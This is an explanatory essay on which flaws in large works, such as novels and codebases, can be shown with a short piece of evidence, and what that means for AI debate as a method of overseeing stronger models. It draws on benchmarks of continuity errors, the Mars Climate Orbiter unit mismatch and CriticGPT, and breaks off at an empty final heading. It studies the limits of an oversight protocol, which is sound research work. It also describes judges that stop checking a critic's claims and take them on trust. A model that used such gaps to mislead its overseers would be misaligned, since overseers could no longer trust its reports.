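# Which flaws in a large work can be shown with a short piece of evidence, and what this means for AI debate

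## Flaws, witnesses and debate

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to assess unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to an agreed limit. A judge, usually a human who knows less than either system, picks the winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. When the debate is about the quality of a piece of work, the *critic* argues that the work is flawed and the *defender* argues that it is sound.

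An *artifact* here is any large work, such as a novel, a codebase, a plan or a proof. Many artifacts are longer than any judge has time to read, so the judge's verdict can rest only on what the debaters show. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of something too large to show whole, such as one region of a ten-gigapixel photograph. They require the revealed part to be genuine, though a critic may choose which part to show and may describe it misleadingly. In their own experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two agents competed over which pixels to reveal. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

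Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes reading-comprehension debates with a similar restriction, in which the judge sees only short, verified quotes that a debater has picked from a story. Early experiments of this kind found no significant benefit from debate, but later ones did. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly. A human judging a very long artifact is in roughly the same position as the judge who sees only quotes, because pages that nobody has time to read are effectively hidden. How well debate works then depends largely on how many pages a critic has to show before the judge can be sure that something is wrong.

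### Parts and witnesses

If a reader looks at each of an artifact's *n* parts alone and marks it good or bad, an agreed rule is needed to combine the *n* marks into one verdict. This is called the *aggregation rule*. In the theoretical paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) compare a rule that accepts a claim only if all of its supporting parts hold up with one that accepts it if most of them do.

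A *witness* is a set of parts that, if left unchanged, make the artifact flawed no matter what the other parts contain. We can test a candidate set by keeping its parts fixed and rewriting everything else as favourably as possible. If the artifact is still flawed, the set is a witness. The *witness size* is the number of parts in the smallest witness.

Suppose the artifact has 500 parts. If all of them must be good, a single bad part is a witness, because the whole fails however good the other 499 are. If more than half must be good, the critic has to show 250 bad parts, because with only 249 the other 251 could all be good. In an artifact of 1,000 parts, the witness under the "all" rule still has one member, while under the "most" rule it has 500. A witness is *short* if its size stays fixed as the artifact grows.

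Under the "all" rule, a bad part is a local defect that anyone who opens the right page will see. A *whole-artifact flaw* is a defect that no single part shows when read alone. A bad majority is one example, because each bad part is compatible with a sound whole. A contradiction is another. If one chapter says a character was born in 1950 and another says 1960, neither chapter looks wrong alone, but together they are a witness of size two. Good and bad marks on single parts cannot express a rule about pairs, but the definition of a witness still applies. The witness for a whole-artifact flaw can therefore be as short as two parts or as long as half the work.

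### Proving a flaw and proving soundness

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has names for this kind of imbalance. It starts with the class P, the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A procedure whose work doubles with every added item does not count as quick.

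NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check, however long they take to find. *The P versus NP Problem* (2022), the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, gives the example of composite numbers. A number can be proved composite by giving a smaller number, greater than 1, that divides it. For example, anyone can check that 8,051 is composite by dividing it by 83, which gives 97.

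coNP is the mirror image, the class of questions whose "no" answers have proofs that are quick to check. Take a logical formula built from variables that can each be true or false, and ask whether every possible setting of the variables makes it false. One setting that makes it true proves that the answer is "no". A "yes" is a claim about every setting at once, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10<sup>30</sup> of them. *Relationships among Classes*, a set of university lecture notes, puts the position cautiously: this question is in coNP and does not appear to be in NP. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, by a short argument. A quick procedure for answering a question becomes a quick procedure for the opposite question if one swaps "yes" and "no" at the end. If P and NP were the same class, then, NP would contain the opposite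 of each of its questions, and NP and coNP would coincide.

"Is this artifact flawed?" behaves like a question in NP whenever a critic can prove a "yes" by producing a witness that is quick to check. "Is this artifact sound?" then behaves like a question in coNP, because the same witness proves a "no". A defender who says the artifact is sound is claiming that no witness exists anywhere in it, and there may be nothing in particular to show as proof. The defender can point to the critic's failure to produce a witness, but how strongly that failure supports the defender depends on how good the critic is at finding flaws and how hard it has tried. Longer debates can help the defender more. Irving and colleagues show that debates with enough turns can in principle settle every question in PSPACE, a class that contains both NP and coNP.

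### Searching for a short witness

The comparison with NP helps explain the difference between the two verdicts, but it is misleading about how hard the flaws are to find. Solutions to the best-known problems in NP are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to find. Flaws with short witnesses are easier to find because a computer can try every combination.

A novel divided into 500 passages contains 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs of passages. If the flaw takes three passages to show, there are 20,708,500 triples. Doubling the length of the novel multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the number of triples by about eight. An artifact with *n* parts has at most *n* to the power *k* groups of *k* parts. For a fixed *k*, this growth is polynomial, which counts as quick. If comparing the members of one group is also quick, then deciding whether the artifact contains such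 a flaw is in P.

By contrast, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, poses the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all. Even 500 people form more than 10<sup>144</sup> different groups of 300. In theory, the problem becomes hard only when the size of the group can grow with the network, but even with the size fixed at 300, searching through *n*<sup>300</sup> possibilities, where *n* is the number of users, is hopeless in practice. A short witness is easy to search for only if it has two or three members rather than hundreds.

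A long witness can still be easy to find. Under the "most" rule, the critic needs 250 bad parts out of 500. There are about 10<sup>149</sup> ways to choose 250 parts, but the critic doesn't have to search through them because it can check each part once and count the bad ones. It can't check people one at a time in the Facebook problem, because whether a person belongs in the group depends on who else is in it.

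A search that is easy for a machine can take too long for a human judge. At one minute per comparison, a person would need 2,079 hours to compare every pair of passages in the 500-passage novel, or about a year of forty-hour weeks. Comparing every triple would take about 166 years on the same schedule. A critic that has already searched the pairs can give the judge just two passages to compare. Debate is useful for flaws like these because the judge has limited time, even though finding them is not computationally hard.

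### Certificate complexity

If a computer can check every pair of passages in a novel, it can establish that no pair is contradictory as surely as it can establish that one is. The problem is then in P, which lies inside both NP and coNP, so these classes do not separate the two verdicts. A judge, however, needs to read only two passages to confirm a contradiction, but the whole book to confirm that there is none.

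A measure called *certificate complexity* captures the difference by counting the parts that someone must reveal in order to prove a verdict. Buhrman and de Wolf (2000), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, give the standard definition. Write 1 for a good part and 0 for a bad one, so that an artifact becomes a string *x* of *n* digits. The aggregation rule is then a function *f* that returns 1 for "sound" and 0 for "flawed". A certificate for *x* is a set *S* of positions whose digits already fix the verdict. The smallest certificate has size

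$$C(f,x)=\min\{\,|S| : f(x')=f(x)\ \text{for every}\ x'\ \text{that agrees with}\ x\ \text{on}\ S\,\}.$$

*On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) uses the same formula and then takes the worst case for each verdict separately. *C*<sub>0</sub>(*f*) is the largest value of *C*(*f*, *x*) among flawed artifacts, and *C*<sub>1</sub>(*f*) is the largest among sound ones. A witness is a certificate for "flawed". Its size depends on the artifact, but under the rule *f* the critic never needs to reveal more than *C*<sub>0</sub>(*f*) parts to show that an artifact is flawed.

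A certificate can contain more than it needs. Callard, Romashchenko and Terrier (2026), in *Recognizable Picture Languages*, illustrate this with a majority vote over seven parts, five of which have been read and were good, bad, good, good and good. The four good parts are already a majority, so the certificate doesn't need to include the bad one, and the two unread parts can't change the result.

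For an artifact of 500 parts the numbers come out as follows.

| The artifact is sound if | Parts needed to prove "flawed" | Parts needed to prove "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| every part is good | 1 | 500 |
| more than half of the parts are good | 250 | 251 |
| no two parts contradict each other | 2 | 500 |
| at least one part is good | 500 | 1 |
| the number of good parts is odd | 500 | 500 |

The row for contradictions is based on the assumption that any unread part could contradict something. In the row for "at least one", the defender has the advantage instead, because the defender can point to one good part while the critic has to show every part. The last row is artificial, but it shows the extreme case, in which a single unread part always leaves the verdict undecided.

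Rules can also be combined, which gives certificate sizes in between. Buhrman and de Wolf mention a function that requires at least one success in each of several equal groups. For example, a textbook of 400 passages, in 20 chapters of 20 passages each, might be sound only if every chapter contains a worked example. The critic can prove a flaw by showing all 20 passages of a chapter with no worked example. The defender can prove soundness by showing one example from each chapter, which is also 20 passages. Both certificates are the square root of the book's length, which is far smaller than the whole book, though not short in the strict sense.

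If a critic gives a certificate listing parts that supposedly prove an artifact flawed, and a defender gives one listing parts that supposedly prove it sound, the two lists must mark at least one part differently. Otherwise an artifact could fit both lists, and it would have to be flawed and sound at once. A judge who can assess the disputed part correctly will learn which list is false. Under the "most" rule, counting gives the same result, because 250 bad parts and 251 good ones make 501, one more than the artifact has.

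Proof can require a lot of checking when a claim holds by a thin margin. Li and colleagues describe a debater who claims that 50 of 99 published papers support some conclusion. If even one of the 50 is wrong, the majority disappears, so an opponent has to check them all. When the margin is wide, an opponent who accepts good odds of being right, rather than proof, can check only a random sample of the papers.

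### Existence, search and checking

Each kind of flaw raises three separate questions: whether a short witness exists, whether a debater can find it, and whether the judge can check it. Certificate complexity determines only whether a short witness exists. It depends on the aggregation rule and the artifact, not on the debaters' abilities.

It is possible to know that a piece of evidence exists without having found it. For example, every composite number has a divisor that would prove it composite, but quick tests can establish that a number is composite without producing a divisor. Similarly, a critic can have good grounds for believing that an artifact is flawed without having a passage to show.

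Much of the theory of debate avoids this difficulty by assuming that debaters have unlimited ability. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge needs to read under that assumption. In their basic construction, one debater writes out the result of every step in a calculation, and the other points to a step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the pointer, that step's result and its two inputs. For a calculation of about a million steps, this is 23 bits, including 20 for the pointer. The construction works because the second debater always knows where the mistake is. Real systems have limited ability, and a long argument can contain an error that neither side can find.

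Experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggest that a judge can fail to verify a flaw even after a critic has found it. One AI system proposed solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether each solution was correct. The experiments compared this setup with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues its case without a critic. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. The critic often supplied something testable, such as an input on which the program failed. Removing the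 later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, as one would expect if most of the improvement came from the critic showing the flaw.

In the other two pairings, debate had no effect. The critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and once a critic took part, the judge verified much less and summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony. The experiment cannot show which of the two conditions matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same ones. The result is still a reason to consider the judge separately, since a correct criticism is of little use to a judge who does not test it.

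Debate can help human judges even when they have nothing to test. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a short debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was not statistically significant. The human judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate, when they had both sides' arguments to weigh but no pair of passages to compare.

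## A novel with two chapters that contradict each other

A contradiction between two chapters is the plainest case of a short witness, and AI-written novels contain real examples. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes a 100,000-word story by the model GPT-5.6 Luna in which a Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. Twenty-five chapters later, the story gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. The model worked from an outline and a summary of the earlier chapters, which it rewrote after each chapter, and over these rewrites 1961 became "approximately 1963".

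### What counts as a continuity error

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, study *continuity errors*, the plot holes in which a story contradicts something it has already established. They write *F* for the set of statements that are true in the world of a story *f*, such as "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street". A statement *φ*<sub>e</sub> in *F* is a continuity error if

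$$\text{isTrue}(f,\;F\setminus\{\phi_e\})\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{isTrue}(f,\;\neg\phi_e).$$

By this definition, a story has a continuity error if one of its statements must be false when everything else in the story is true. The witness consists of that statement and the others needed to refute it. In Dr. Vale's case, one other statement is enough, but the definition allows any number.

The definition does not identify which chapter is wrong, because whichever date we set aside, the other refutes it. This doesn't matter to a critic, who only has to prove that the two dates conflict. The definition works less well for a story with two unrelated contradictions. Whichever statement we set aside, at least one contradiction remains, and in standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so every sentence in the story would count as an error. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that this is too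 strict, because readers can still make sense of a story in which a character's wound moves without explanation. We can avoid this problem by looking for the smallest set of statements that cannot all be true.

### Planting contradictions in short stories

To test whether AI models can find continuity errors, Ahuja and colleagues needed stories with errors in known places. They had a language model divide a story into three acts, list the facts the first act establishes, and pick one that matters moderately to the later plot. The model then rewrote the whole story as if that fact were false. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so that the later acts contradicted the fact. In one example, the first act describes an old farmer who "was never known to speak of his own affairs". After he disappears, his neighbours trade theories based on the personal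 stories he had told them over the years.

A language model then judged five times whether the changed lines contradicted the first act, and a story stayed in only if at least four of the five answers were yes. At least three people checked each remaining story, and about 70% passed. The benchmark, FlawedFictions, has 207 altered stories and 207 untouched ones, which average 731 words. A second set of 200 fairy tales, 97 of them altered, averages 2,703 words per story.

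In the benchmark's easy task, a model says whether a story contains an error. In the harder task, it must also point to the sentences that contain the error and the sentences they contradict, which amounts to producing the witness. The model gets credit for a flawed story if it names at least one correct sentence from each group, and for a sound story if it reports no error, so a program that always answers "no error" scores about 0.50. For comparison, nine undergraduates studying English read 50 of the shorter stories, with three readings of each.

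| | Yes/no, short stories | Locating, short stories | Yes/no, long stories | Locating, long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Human readers | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a verifier | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| o1 (medium effort) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Comparing every pair of sentences | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

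The locating scores make some models look better at finding witnesses than they were. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.65 on the short stories mostly because it rarely flagged a story without a flaw. It pointed to the right passages in only 32% of the flawed short stories and 12% of the flawed long ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 64% and 33%, but with many more false alarms. The short stories were also tested with a verifier, a second copy of the model that checked each reported error. Adding it raised the share of flags that were correct from 73% to 81%, but lowered the share of flawed stories caught from 83% to 63%.

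The last row of the table is the most informative about witnesses, because it shows that an exhaustive search for them depends on how reliable each comparison is. A small model trained to recognise contradictions between two sentences compared every pair of sentences in each story. It found an apparent contradiction in every flawed story, but also in nearly every sound one, and it almost never located the real error. Sentences that agree in context often seem to contradict each other in isolation. In a novel of 500 passages, a test that compares every pair and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 1,250 false alarms.

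### Newer results

The models in the table date from early 2025 or before. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, trained a small model on part of FlawedFictions, rewarding it for correct yes-or-no answers. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 89% on a held-out test set of only about 62 stories. One variant reached 85% with an average of about eight tokens (words or pieces of words) per story, which is too few to quote two passages. A critic like this could be right about most of the stories without giving a judge anything to check.

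Training on the benchmark may also have taught the model to spot flawed stories by a change in style rather than by their contradictions. Every flawed story contains sentences written by a language model, while every sound story is unaltered older prose.

Wan and Chen tested detection over much longer distances. They inserted pairs of openly contradictory statements into AI-written stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words and asked a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to list the contradictions. It reported all 120, including pairs about 101,000 words apart. A weaker model they had tried earlier found 93% in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones. Distance alone therefore no longer prevents a good model from finding a contradiction, at least when the contradiction is conspicuous. False alarms are still a problem, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro also reported the targeted type of contradiction for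 6 of 24 inserted pairs that were consistent.

### Contradictions in AI-written stories

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones writers make by accident. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental errors using ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Their automated checker uses OpenAI's o4-mini to pick out suspicious passages, compare them two at a time, and record each contradiction as a pair of quotations with their positions and an explanation. A critic could show each entry to a judge as a candidate witness. The checker covers characters, factual details, timeline and plot, world-building, and style. It found the following rates for models released up to 2025.

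| Model | Reported errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 |
| Grok 4 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 1.300 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 |

These rates are useful for comparing the models, but they probably understate the number of errors. When Li, Guo and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, the checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found fewer than one in five of the planted errors. If the checker did equally well on accidental errors, the true rates would be about 1.6 times the reported ones.

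The correction could be much larger, because small changes to a checker's instructions can greatly change how many contradictions it reports. Wan and Chen adapted the benchmark for longer stories and found that explicitly marking every chapter as one to check nearly tripled the number of reports on 20 stories, while the share that were correct stayed about the same. With this version, stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in a single pass had about 8 reported contradictions per 10,000 words, 70 times GPT-5's rate in the table. The newer model probably doesn't contradict itself 70 times as often. Some of the difference comes from double counting, since the newer checker reported each planted contradiction under about four headings on average.

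In ConStory-Bench, the number of errors in a story grows roughly in proportion to its length, although the correlation is much stronger for some models (0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) than for others (0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). Proportional growth suggests that each new passage carries about the same risk of error however much text comes before it. If every pair of passages were equally likely to contradict each other, doubling the length would roughly quadruple the errors.

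When Wan and Chen had a model check complete stories of 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words, it reported an average of 3.7, 6.8 and 9.3 contradictions. The count grew more slowly than the length, which they attribute to the checker's inability to list every contradiction in so long a text. They therefore counted only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while letting the checker use all the earlier text as evidence. For stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from a running summary, the rate rose from 9.2 per 10,000 words in stories of 10,000 words to 11.8 in stories of 100,000. This is a small increase, given that the passages checked in the longer stories had, on average, about nineteen times as much earlier text to contradict. Since the rate did not fall with length, a longer novel gives a critic more contradictions to choose from.

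### Background beliefs

The two quotations are rarely the whole witness. In the film *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, and reporters then try to discover the meaning of his last word, "Rosebud". The contradiction depends on a belief that the film never states, which is that nobody hears the last words of a person who dies alone. Ahuja and colleagues extend their definition to cover such cases:

$$\text{isTrue}(f,\;F\setminus\{\phi_e\})\;\wedge\;\text{isTrue}(f,\;\text{TF}(F\setminus\{\phi_e\}))\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{isTrue}(f,\;\neg\phi_e).$$

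Here TF(*F* \ {*φ*<sub>e</sub>}) stands for the reader's own beliefs that carry over into the story. The philosopher David Lewis's test for which beliefs carry over compares the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. A belief carries over if some such world where it holds is closer to the reader's picture of reality than any such world where it fails. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Conan Doyle never says whether Baker Street is nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, but readers can assume that it is, because nothing in the stories suggests a rearranged London.

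These beliefs are hidden parts of the witness. They add nothing to its size, because the critic doesn't have to show what the judge already believes, but the proof fails if one of them is false in the story. Dr. Watson has a war wound in his arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his knee in the next, which is a contradiction only if he was wounded once. One published example from ConStory-Bench pairs a sentence about Dorian's blue eyes with one about Kael and his twin, who have "matching emerald eyes". To see the contradiction, the judge also has to know that Dorian is the twin and assume that eyes don't change colour in this world.

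The witness size can also depend on what the judge knows. In *Titanic*, Jack mentions fishing at Lake Wissota, an artificial lake created in 1917, five years after the ship sank. A judge who knows the lake's history needs only that line to see the error, but the critic can't prove it to any other judge without evidence from outside the film.

A critic can also rely on a false background belief. In a version of *Sleeping Beauty*, a countryman says that about fifty years ago his father told him of a princess who must sleep for a hundred years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction, because the hundred years had already passed when the countryman spoke. It had assumed that the princess fell asleep when he heard the story, although his father had heard it from the countryman's grandfather. If the critic had to write out this assumption next to the two quotations, a judge could see the mistake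 without reading the rest of the tale.

### What the defender can reply

A character's lie can contradict the facts of a story without making the story inconsistent. In a Norwegian folk tale, a traveller's white bear chases a pack of trolls out of Halvor's house. A year later a troll asks whether Halvor still has his "big cat", and Halvor says that she is at home under the stove with seven kittens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected that the bear belonged to the traveller. The defender can answer that Halvor is bluffing to keep the trolls away. GPT-4o made a similar mistake about a merchant who promises a poor woman food in exchange for a pearl and never delivers it, even though the story explicitly describes him as crafty.

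An unreliable narrator gives the defender a broader excuse, because a confused or dishonest narrator could have got almost anything wrong. Under the strict definition, a witness must show that the artifact is flawed whatever the remaining parts say. Dr. Vale's two birth dates are not a witness if the judge allows for every possible explanation, because another chapter could always reveal that she lies about her age. The defender could then excuse any contradiction in any novel by calling the narrator unreliable. The dates become a witness if both sides agree beforehand to treat plain statements as true unless the novel gives a reason to doubt them. The critic then shows the two dates, and the defender has to find a passage that explains them.

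The explanation is usually short too. Ahuja and colleagues describe a fairy tale in which a dragon begins a year-long sleep and later chases a prince. The original is consistent because the dragon's brothers wake him, but a summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku left that event out. If the debate is about the original, the defender can answer the critic by quoting one sentence. If it is about the summary, the critic cannot quote a missing waking scene, just as it could not quote the missing ending of a dropped subplot. But if the defender has searched the whole text and cannot produce the scene, that is good evidence that the scene is missing.

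Sometimes the critic can rule out an excuse by showing one more passage. In the novel about Dr. Vale, a videotape implants false childhood memories, which could be used to excuse a wrong birth date. The critic can respond with the passage that limits the tape's effect to people born after 1990, so it cannot have affected Dr. Vale whether she was born in 1961 or 1963.

The judge also has to recognise when a story explains an apparent contradiction. Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o add text to their altered stories to explain away the planted errors, then used these repaired stories as the examples without errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on this version of the test. Nobody checked the repairs, so some contradictions may have survived, but the result could also mean that the models notice contradictions more readily than explanations. To guard against this problem when using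 an AI judge to train a story-writing model, Wan and Chen told the judge not to count lies, disputed testimony, dreams, figurative language or established supernatural rules as contradictions.

### Three statements that clash only together

Suppose that three chapters of a novel each say something about the order of events:

- Chapter 3: the fire happened before the wedding.
- Chapter 11: the wedding happened before the trial.
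- Chapter 20: the trial happened before the fire.

Any two of these statements can be true together. Chapters 3 and 11 give the order fire, wedding, trial; chapters 11 and 20 give wedding, trial, fire; and chapters 3 and 20 give trial, fire, wedding. But all three statements together would put the fire before itself. The witness size is therefore three, and a critic who showed only two of the chapters would not prove a contradiction.

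A checker that compares these chapters two at a time, without any other context, will pass all three pairs. ConStory-Bench contains a similar published example. A box of books is labeled "Donations - 1983", and a character named Caroline says the books were donated when she was in middle school. These statements contradict each other only when combined with a third fact, that she was in middle school in the late 1970s. The checker quoted only the first two statements and put the third fact in its explanation. If that fact comes from the story, the witness has three parts, and the judge should see all of them. If the checker inferred it, the defender can challenge it.

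A program can find the clash among the three chapters without testing every group of three. It reads each passage once, draws an arrow from each event to any event that the text places after it, and looks for a loop. The same method finds loops of four, ten or fifty statements, so a contradiction about the order of events can have a witness of any size. The same is true of a plan whose requirements conflict only when taken together. For the three chapters, the judge has to read only three sentences and accept that the novel doesn't involve time travel.

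## Two software modules whose interfaces do not fit

Different people often write the modules of a large program separately. An *interface* is the set of rules by which modules exchange data, such as the names of functions, the order of their inputs and the units of their numbers. When two modules follow different rules, the program can fail even though each module works alone. This flaw is like a contradiction between two chapters, but software projects often have a written specification, so there is less room to argue about what counts as a contradiction.

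### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, as it entered orbit around Mars. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with flywheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in the wheels. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so navigators on Earth had to allow for it. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to the thruster data the navigators used.

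The ground program SM_FORCES calculated the impulse of each firing, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file in pound-force seconds. The project's interface specification required newton-seconds, and the navigation software assumed the numbers were in that unit. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons. If a thruster delivered 10 pound-force seconds, the file contained 10 instead of 44.5, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* that Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which built the spacecraft, supplied the data, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did the navigation.

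Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft's asymmetrical solar array. Over nine months the errors added up to about 170 km. The spacecraft was supposed to make its first pass 226 km above Mars. The navigators' estimate of this altitude fell to 150–170 km in the final week, and to 110 km about an hour before arrival. The lowest survivable altitude was 80 km. A later calculation with the correct units gave 57 km.

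Several checks could have caught the mistake. NASA (2009) concluded that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the interface specification properly. The investigation board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. Errors in the file's format kept the navigators from using it for four months. They started using it in April 1999 and saw within about a week that something was wrong. But they could measure the spacecraft's speed only along the line of sight to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. They discussed the discrepancies by e-mail but did not file a formal report. The spacecraft's software also calculated the effect of each firing, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of these data until long after launch.

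### The two places

To show the fault, it is enough to compare the output of SM_FORCES, which is in pound-force seconds, with the line of the specification that requires newton-seconds. Neither looks wrong alone, because both are legitimate units of impulse. A judge can see the conflict without knowing anything about orbits.

The critic should show the judge the output of SM_FORCES and the specification for that output. If the critic instead showed SM_FORCES and the navigation software, the defender could answer that a third program converts the numbers on the way, and the judge would need to know whether one exists. The specification applies to the output of SM_FORCES itself, so that output is wrong whatever happens to it afterwards. The output and the specification are therefore a witness in the strict sense, but they prove only that the software breaks its specification. To prove that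 the mistake would destroy the spacecraft, the critic would also need to show how often the thrusters fired and in which direction.

The example also shows that a short witness can go unnoticed for months. The navigators had evidence of a problem from April, but the mismatch came to light only on 29 September, six days after the loss and two days after they consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies.

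### Mismatches in declarations and in behaviour

Some mismatches can be seen by comparing two *declarations*, the places where code or its documentation specifies a name, a type, a unit or the order of a function's inputs. *The Specification Gap* (2026) describes a program that looks for such conflicts between two AI agents' code before anyone combines it. In one case, the program reported that Agent A had stored a collection of students as a list, which organizes items by position, while Agent B had used a dictionary, which organizes them by key. The program's report identifies both declarations, so a critic could give it to a judge unchanged.

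A computer can often find these mismatches without an AI critic. *RepoDebug* (2025) includes planted bugs that span files, such as an incorrect import from another module. Only about 5% of all its planted bugs get past compilation and the start of a run without an obvious failure. Those that do can involve two values of the same type, because the compiler accepts either one in place of the other. For example, a program might store both pounds and newtons as ordinary numbers.

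Other mismatches appear only in behaviour. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One programmer adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after the first look-up, and changes the existing update function to clear the old copy. Another programmer, who hasn't seen the cache, adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes only to the database. The names, types and units all agree. The fault appears in a sequence of three calls:

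1. Look up the price of an item. The answer is 100, and the cache stores it.
2. Use the new function to change the price to 80. Only the database changes.
3. Look up the price again. The answer is still 100.

The witness here consists of the two programmers' changes and this *execution*, the sequence of steps that produces the failure. The critic must also state what should have happened, in this case that the second look-up should return 80, because an execution alone doesn't show that the program's behavior is wrong.

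Some executions are much longer. If one module opens a file and each module was written to leave closing it to the other, a single call appears to work. The program may fail only after thousands of calls have left thousands of files open. The critic can still describe the execution briefly, by giving the call and the number of repetitions, and the judge can run it without reading every step. Timing faults are harder to show because the critic has to specify the order in which the modules act. For example, two modules might each reserve a resource that the other needs and then wait for each other forever, but only if both make their first reservation before either makes its second.

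Most bugs can be shown with simpler evidence. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) classified 2,444 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects had fixed. About 74% appeared when the program received a particular input, while 7% depended on timing, simultaneous operations or heavy load. Either kind of failure can show up in a single run, whereas proving that a program leaks a secret may require comparing two runs.

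### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early AI system trained to point out faults in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. CriticGPT attached each comment in its critiques to a quoted piece of code.

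The researchers compared CriticGPT with human reviewers who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human reviewers' 63% of the time, without knowing who had written each one.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than the human reviewers, though less often than ChatGPT. When people edited its critiques, the rate fell to between CriticGPT's and that of people working alone. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. They called the rate of invented bugs and trivial objections "still quite high" in absolute terms.

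In a separate test, people had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a difficult programming problem, without running either. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices, apparently because the critic couldn't find the bugs.

None of this tested interface mismatches between files. The pieces of code averaged only a few hundred tokens, and the critic had no access to other files. McAleese and colleagues also did not study bugs spread over many lines.

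### Reviewing whole projects

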